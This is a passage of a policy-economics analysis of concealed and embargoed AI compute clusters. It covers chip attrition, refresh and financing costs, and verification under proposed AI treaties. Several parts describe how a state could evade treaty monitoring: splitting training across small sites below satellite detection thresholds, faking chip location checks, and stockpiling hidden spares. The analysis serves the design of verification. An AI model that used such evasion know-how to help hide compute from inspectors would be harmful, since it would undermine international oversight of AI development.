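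Sealand also relied on Britain, whose laws HavenCo was trying to escape. When a fire broke out in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only guard and a tug sprayed the fort with water. The fire caused an estimated £500,000 of damage, more than five times the yearly income from ten customers on the cheapest plan.

A modern AI cluster would share only some of HavenCo's problems. Its owner could bring a trained model to the site on a disk and answer text queries over a bad connection, since even a 128-kilobit-per-second link could carry about 4,000 tokens a second. But an offshore company that rents out computing would still need banks, and customers with a reason to prefer it to a cheaper data center on land. A military program needs neither, so HavenCo's failure is only weak evidence about whether such a program would fail.

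### No operator was completely cut off

None of these operators was as isolated as the owner of a concealed cluster would be. Chinese owners had a gray market, a domestic chip industry and data centers abroad. Russian owners may have had other sources too, and HavenCo never needed any. The cases show that restrictions on sales don't cut off supply, but not how a cluster fares once supply stops.

Three cases are a small sample, and their records are biased in different ways. The Russian machines are publicly known because their owners listed them before the sanctions. The repair firms spoke anonymously and gain from demand for repairs. Much of the HavenCo story comes from a founder who had fallen out with his partners, although Grimmelmann also uses government archives and company documents. A cluster that had stayed hidden for ten years would leave no public record, so the known cases can't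 show how often such projects succeed.

An agreement that monitored chip production could cut off the supply that kept China's stock growing. If all new supply had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have shrunk to about 600,000 after five years at 2 percent annual attrition. At 9 percent, about 410,000 would remain without repairs, or about 520,000 if workshops could fix half the broken chips. The workshops would need parts that nobody was making, and would probably have to take more of them from dead cards each year.

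## Cost models: building once against keeping a cluster running

Chinese and Russian operators haven't published what they spend to keep their clusters running, but chip prices, failure rates and growth rates are enough for a rough estimate. The example is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that runs for ten years, and the arithmetic is easy to redo with other numbers.

### What the cluster costs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. If networking takes 15 to 20 percent of hardware spending, as it does in Nvidia's data-center revenue, the price per chip with a network is $37,000 to $39,000. The model rounds this to $40,000, so the hardware costs $4 billion. (If the $500,000 buys bare chips without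 servers, the figure is above $50,000. Every hardware cost below would then rise in the same proportion.)

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, servers and network | 100,000 at $40,000 | $4.0 billion once |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 106 megawatts of server power at $14 billion per gigawatt | $1.5 billion once |
| Electricity | 138 megawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $121 million a year |
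| Staff | 200 people at $200,000 (invented) | $40 million a year |
| Repairs, apart from dead accelerators | 1 percent of the hardware price | $40 million a year |

The repair allowance is the 3 percent a year that Zhuang and colleagues use for maintenance, less an assumed 2 percent for accelerators that fail for good, which are counted separately. In this model, building the cluster costs $5.5 billion, and running it costs about $200 million a year, or $2.0 billion over ten years. Running it would cost another $130 million a year if electricity cost 20.8 cents, the price of power from gas in the replacement example. The model leaves out interest and inflation.

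The cost of later purchases depends on price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give an improvement of about 1.3 times a year. If price-performance improves by a factor m each year, then after t years the same speed costs this share of its original price:

1 / m^t

With m at 1.3, the share is 77 percent after one year, 27 percent after five and 7 percent after ten.

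The rate is an average. A B300 costs $50,000, against $30,000 for an H100, and gives 1.36 times as much eight-bit speed per dollar and 2.73 times as much four-bit speed per dollar. It came out a little under three years after the H100, so speed per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.12 a year for eight-bit work, which is below the average, and about 1.44 a year for four-bit work, which is above it.

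### Three ways to keep it

An owner who runs the cluster to failure buys no replacement accelerators. At 2 percent attrition a year, about 82,000 of the original 100,000 still work after ten years. Over the decade, the cluster does about 90 percent of the work it would have done without failures.

An owner can restore the cluster's original speed by replacing all the hardware at the end of year five, when the same speed costs $1.08 billion, or 27 percent of the first purchase. The cluster loses nearly a tenth of its speed in the five years before the replacement and nearly a tenth in the five years after it.

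The refresh also cuts the electricity bill. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 10.5 over five years. The site would then draw 13 megawatts instead of 138, and the owner would save almost $550 million on power in the remaining five years, half the price of the refresh. That is probably optimistic, because performance per watt in eight-bit work improved by a factor of only about 1.1 a year from the H100 to the B300. At that rate the saving would be $240 million.

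Speed per chip has also grown about 1.6 times a year, so the refresh would need only about 9,500 accelerators, though each would cost much more than an H100 did. A smuggler would have far fewer chips to move than for the original cluster. If the new chips use a tenth of the power, a concealed site's power demand would also fall close to 10 megawatts, the level at which data centers start to become hard to detect by satellite.

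An owner who wants to keep the cluster's rank among the leaders faces a completely different bill. Leading clusters have grown about 2.5 times a year, so the owner's hardware spending has to grow by

2.5 / 1.3 = 1.9 times a year

This is close to what happened. The hardware cost of leading clusters roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025.

Suppose this owner keeps every chip that still works. At the end of the first year, the cluster must be 2.5 times as fast as when it opened. The surviving chips supply 0.98 times the original speed, so the owner must buy another 1.52 times, at 77 percent of the original price per unit of speed. This costs $4.7 billion, more than the first purchase. The yearly cost rises to $9 billion in the second year, $17 billion in the third and $64 billion in the fifth.

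| Over ten years | Run to failure | One refresh in year five | Keep rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First build | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Later hardware | None | $1.1 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Power, staff and repairs | $2.0 billion | At most $2.0 billion | Much more |
| Speed at the end, compared with opening day | 82% | 90% | About 3,800 times |

Nobody will sustain the spending in the last column for ten years. The ninth purchase alone would cost $875 billion, more than the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Growth has to slow before then, both for the leaders and for anyone trying to keep up with them. But even three years of keeping up costs $31 billion, almost eight times the price of the original hardware.

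For the other two owners, the first build costs more than keeping the cluster running. Building it costs $5.5 billion, while keeping it for ten years costs $2.0 billion without a refresh and at most $3.1 billion with one. Only an owner who measures the cluster against its rivals spends more money on keeping it than on building it.

### Refresh intervals, premiums and failures

The next table shows the ten-year cost of all hardware bought after the initial build, for an owner who keeps the cluster's speed constant, at different refresh intervals. The three-year interval is the longest useful life in Princeton CITP's estimate. The eight-year interval is the age of the TPUs that Google said it was still running at full utilization. The premium applies only to refreshes, because an owner may have built the cluster before losing normal access to chips.

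| Full refresh | No premium | 50% premium | 100% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three years (three times) | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.1 billion |
| In year five | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| In year eight | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion |

The refresh interval affects cost more than the price premium. An owner who pays double but waits until year eight to refresh spends a third as much as one who refreshes every three years at normal prices. Refreshing every four years, which IFP gives as the time earlier GPU generations stayed in frontier training, would mean two refreshes for a total of $1.9 billion.

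Refreshes cost more than the whole original site only if the owner replaces everything every three years and pays a premium of more than 81 percent. B300 servers sell on China's black market for 4.7 times the normal price, and at that multiple even the single refresh in year five costs $5.1 billion. An embargoed owner who faces such prices and only wants to maintain the cluster's speed has a strong reason to repair old chips instead.

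Replacing only the failed chips at the end of each year, at falling prices, costs far less than a full refresh:

| Attrition a year | Replace only failed chips | Replace failed chips and refresh in year five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $60 million | $1.1 billion |
| 2% | $240 million | $1.3 billion |
| 9% | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

A complete refresh mainly protects the owner against rising failure rates as chips age. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but five-year-old chips may start to fail faster, as Titan's warmest GPUs did. At 9 percent attrition, replacing failures one by one costs as much as a complete refresh, so an owner who sees failures climb toward that rate should probably buy new hardware.

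Slower progress raises all the figures. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.12 a year, the eight-bit rate, the refresh in year five costs $2.3 billion, and refreshing every three years costs $6.3 billion before any premium. At the four-bit rate of 1.44, the refresh in year five costs $650 million. The type of work therefore changes the result about as much as doubling the chip price.

### If computing gets dearer

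The model assumes that the price of computing falls, but in September 2026 a used B200 was worth 158 percent of its launch price. If a similar surge lifted prices 58 percent above their usual downward trend in year five, the refresh that year would cost $1.7 billion, or 43 percent of the first purchase.

If computing instead stays 58 percent more expensive than when the cluster opened, the same refresh costs $6.3 billion, more than the original hardware, building and power equipment combined. That would require five years with no net improvement in price-performance, a long break from the trend. The 2026 rise came mostly from a chip shortage, and factories can eventually make more chips. Still, a shortage can easily last long enough to make one refresh much more expensive.

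The owner can usually wait. On the normal trend, each year of delay lowers the refresh price by 23 percent, while the cluster loses another 2 percent of its chips if attrition runs at that rate. A price surge doesn't raise costs for an owner who runs the chips until they fail, because that owner buys no replacements. If the chips earn rent, the surge makes them more valuable.

An owner who must keep the cluster's rank has to buy 1.52 times its existing speed in the first year. A 58 percent surge therefore immediately raises the bill from $4.7 billion to $7.4 billion, and the owner can't wait without losing rank.

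### Paying for it, and who can refuse

A commercial builder doesn't need $4 billion in cash, because it can borrow against the chips and long rental contracts with customers. Suppose a lender puts up 80 percent of the hardware price, $3.2 billion, for five years at a fixed 10 percent interest rate. The builder then pays $844 million a year on the loan. The facility costs another $190 million a year at Epoch AI's 13 cents per dollar, and running the cluster costs $200 million.

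If customers rent each chip for 60 percent of the year, the builder covers these payments at a rent of $2.36 an hour. The $2.74 paid for completed H100 rentals in October 2026 would be enough, but the $1.70 paid under one-year contracts a year earlier would have left a shortfall of about $345 million a year. A five-year contract at a good rate would protect the builder from such low rents. The chips are weaker security than that contract, because each new generation can cut their resale price.

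A secret program can't borrow this way, so it has to pay the $5.5 billion itself, along with $200 million a year and the refresh if it wants one. A state could prepare for the refresh fairly easily by setting aside $840 million on opening day, which at 5 percent interest would grow to the $1.08 billion needed in year five.

An embargoed owner is somewhere between the two. Companies in Shanghai have borrowed against restricted chips, so domestic banks can replace foreign ones. An offshore company could borrow abroad, but the lender would probably want the right to inspect and seize the chips, which would bring back some of the outside control the owner moved offshore to escape.

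An owner who can afford to replace a cluster's hardware may still be unable to buy it. A large purchase may need a seller, a bank to move the payment, a shipper and an insurer, and any of them can refuse at each refresh. If each of the four refuses one time in ten, and the owner has no alternative, a refresh succeeds 66 percent of the time, and three refreshes all succeed 28 percent of the time.

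These probabilities are invented, and refusals probably aren't independent, since one government's new rule can make all four parties refuse at once. Whether the owner has alternatives matters more than the exact numbers. With a second seller, bank, shipper and insurer, each also refusing one time in ten, a single refresh succeeds 96 percent of the time and all three succeed 89 percent of the time. China's gray market, which kept supplying chips despite the indictments, seems to work this way.

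Every purchase also leaves records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and find that two include financial intelligence, which would let investigators follow the payments. An owner who builds once and never refreshes leaves one large set of transactions, compared with four for an owner who refreshes every three years.

Embargoed users can rent hardware abroad, leaving the foreign owner to buy and replace it. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips located outside China, subject to restrictions on their use and checks against sanctions lists. But the owner can see who the customer is and can end the lease, so renting helps a company with ordinary work much more than a program that needs secrecy.

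### Agreements that would monitor chip production

A cluster owner can find another seller only while unmonitored chips are for sale. Several proposals for international agreements would end that supply by monitoring chip factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of such an agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored ones, and finding existing chips that are hidden. Six of the eight proposals they compare would track chip production. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts, because nobody can add to the hidden stock later.

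*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a state could cheat at the factory. It could ship undeclared chips from a known plant, install undeclared machines there, or build a secret plant. Inspectors could compare the plant's purchases of materials with its declared output, permanently monitor everything that leaves, and search inside for extra machines. A state could also divert chips from a declared data center or warehouse, so inspections would have to extend beyond the factory.

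Scher and Thiergart make the case for following chips instead of looking for data centers. Their main worry is distributed training, in which several sites work on one model together. A state that wanted 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run could split them among 20 sites of 5,000. Each would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state would gladly accept a run that cost 30 percent more for the sake of secrecy. (The 30 percent is an illustration, not a measurement.)

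They also point out that AI accounts for less than a fifth of data centers' power use, so inspectors who searched every large data center would spend most of their time in places without AI chips. Some of those places handle classified government work, and states would resist letting foreigners in. By contrast, fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips.

Inspectors could already track chips by counting them, sealing off exits and leaving cameras running, but they would need access to the sites. Servers around the world could check the location of future chips by timing how quickly they answer signals. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its answers. They would still monitor data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

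None of this finds chips that left the factory years ago, of which perhaps a million are unaccounted for. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known small companies. They conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult.

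Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier gives some support to the 10-megawatt limit on detection. It found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The sample is very small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better, though no operator in the sample was trying to hide a data center.

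Besides its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At the 40 percent utilization used earlier, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach the approval threshold and five years to reach the ban, so one such group poses little threat. A state could still scatter thousands of these groups, but a training run spread across them would waste a lot of time on communication.

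The treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It propose monitoring memory production, chip fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly, and the machines that print the finest circuits. If monitoring fails, their fallback is to stop making AI chips.

The notes would allow member states to buy chips fairly freely but would restrict the equipment for making them. Chips typically last only a few years, so they have a "relatively short-term effect", while a factory can keep producing for a long time. The concern is that a country could join, build up its capacity and then leave.

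The notes treat chip life as independent of the treaty, but a ban on large training runs would lengthen the time chips stay useful for frontier work. If a country bought 100,000 accelerators as a member and left with them after five years, it would still have about 90,000 working chips at 2 percent attrition a year, and no other country would have used that time to train a much stronger model. The notes are right that factories are the bigger concern, but they underrate what a country could do with chips alone.

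### If the frontier stops

Four of the proposals limit total training computation, and Koopmanschap and Barten list their limits as ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long the model's 100,000 H100s would take to reach each limit if the chips stayed hidden, again at 40 percent utilization.

| Forbidden training run | New cluster | After ten years, 2% attrition | After ten years, 9% attrition |
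|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 days | 3.6 days | 7.5 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 9.6 months | 11.8 months | 2.1 years |

If leading clusters grew 2.5-fold each year, this cluster would have about one ten-thousandth of the leader's speed after a decade. Under an agreement that halts large training runs, it can still complete a forbidden run in less than a day, and only physical failure reduces its capacity. Attrition of 9 percent makes little practical difference for the smaller limits, but it matters more for the 10²⁷ limit because leaks and breakdowns have more time to occur during a two-year run.

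Some obsolescence would remain, because MIRI's draft lets factories keep making chips for permitted uses. The monitored sites would therefore become better than the hidden cluster at running existing models. If the agreement collapsed, their owners could immediately start training on much faster hardware, and the hidden cluster's head start would give it an advantage only until they caught up.

Better training methods can make a hidden cluster more useful even as its chips fail. At the common estimate of a threefold gain each year, two years of research would make the cluster nine times as useful, while failures would remove 4 percent of its chips. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason. Such restrictions are harder to verify than a count of chips, but they probably affect what a hidden cluster can do more than its age does.

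The calculation changes when the agreement slows the frontier without halting it. In the Plan A scenario that Astral Codex Ten summarizes, the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI together, while a possible hidden project keeps 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips produced, or about 300,000. After ten years, about 250,000 of these would survive at 2 percent annual attrition, and about 120,000 at 9 percent. If the monitored stock meanwhile grew by half each year (an invented rate), the hidden chips would fall from 1.5 percent of the world's computing power to about 0.02 percent, mostly because of growth elsewhere.

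The scenario's estimate of more than ten years for the hidden project depends on survival rates like these, but the summary gives none. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the largest possible hidden stock but not how fast it would shrink, so the rates here come from the records of ordinary data centers. Survival rates might be lower at a hidden site, especially if its owner limits cooling to avoid attention.

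Failure records don't support the assumption, sometimes made, that all GPUs break after about five years, so an agreement can't count on outwaiting a hidden cluster in that time. But researchers at MIRI think a halt may need to last for decades, and over that long, attrition becomes a serious constraint. After thirty years, 55 percent of the chips would remain if 2 percent failed each year, and only 6 percent would remain if 9 percent did. No accelerator has run for anything close to thirty years, and the failure rate would probably rise long before then.

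The owner could delay the decline by buying spares before the agreement starts. At 2 percent attrition, ten years' worth of spares would cost $800 million at the model's price. Buying replacements year by year on an open market would cost $240 million, so losing later supply adds about $560 million, roughly a tenth of the price of building the cluster. At 9 percent, the spares would cost $3.6 billion, and the owner would also have to hide them from the inspectors.
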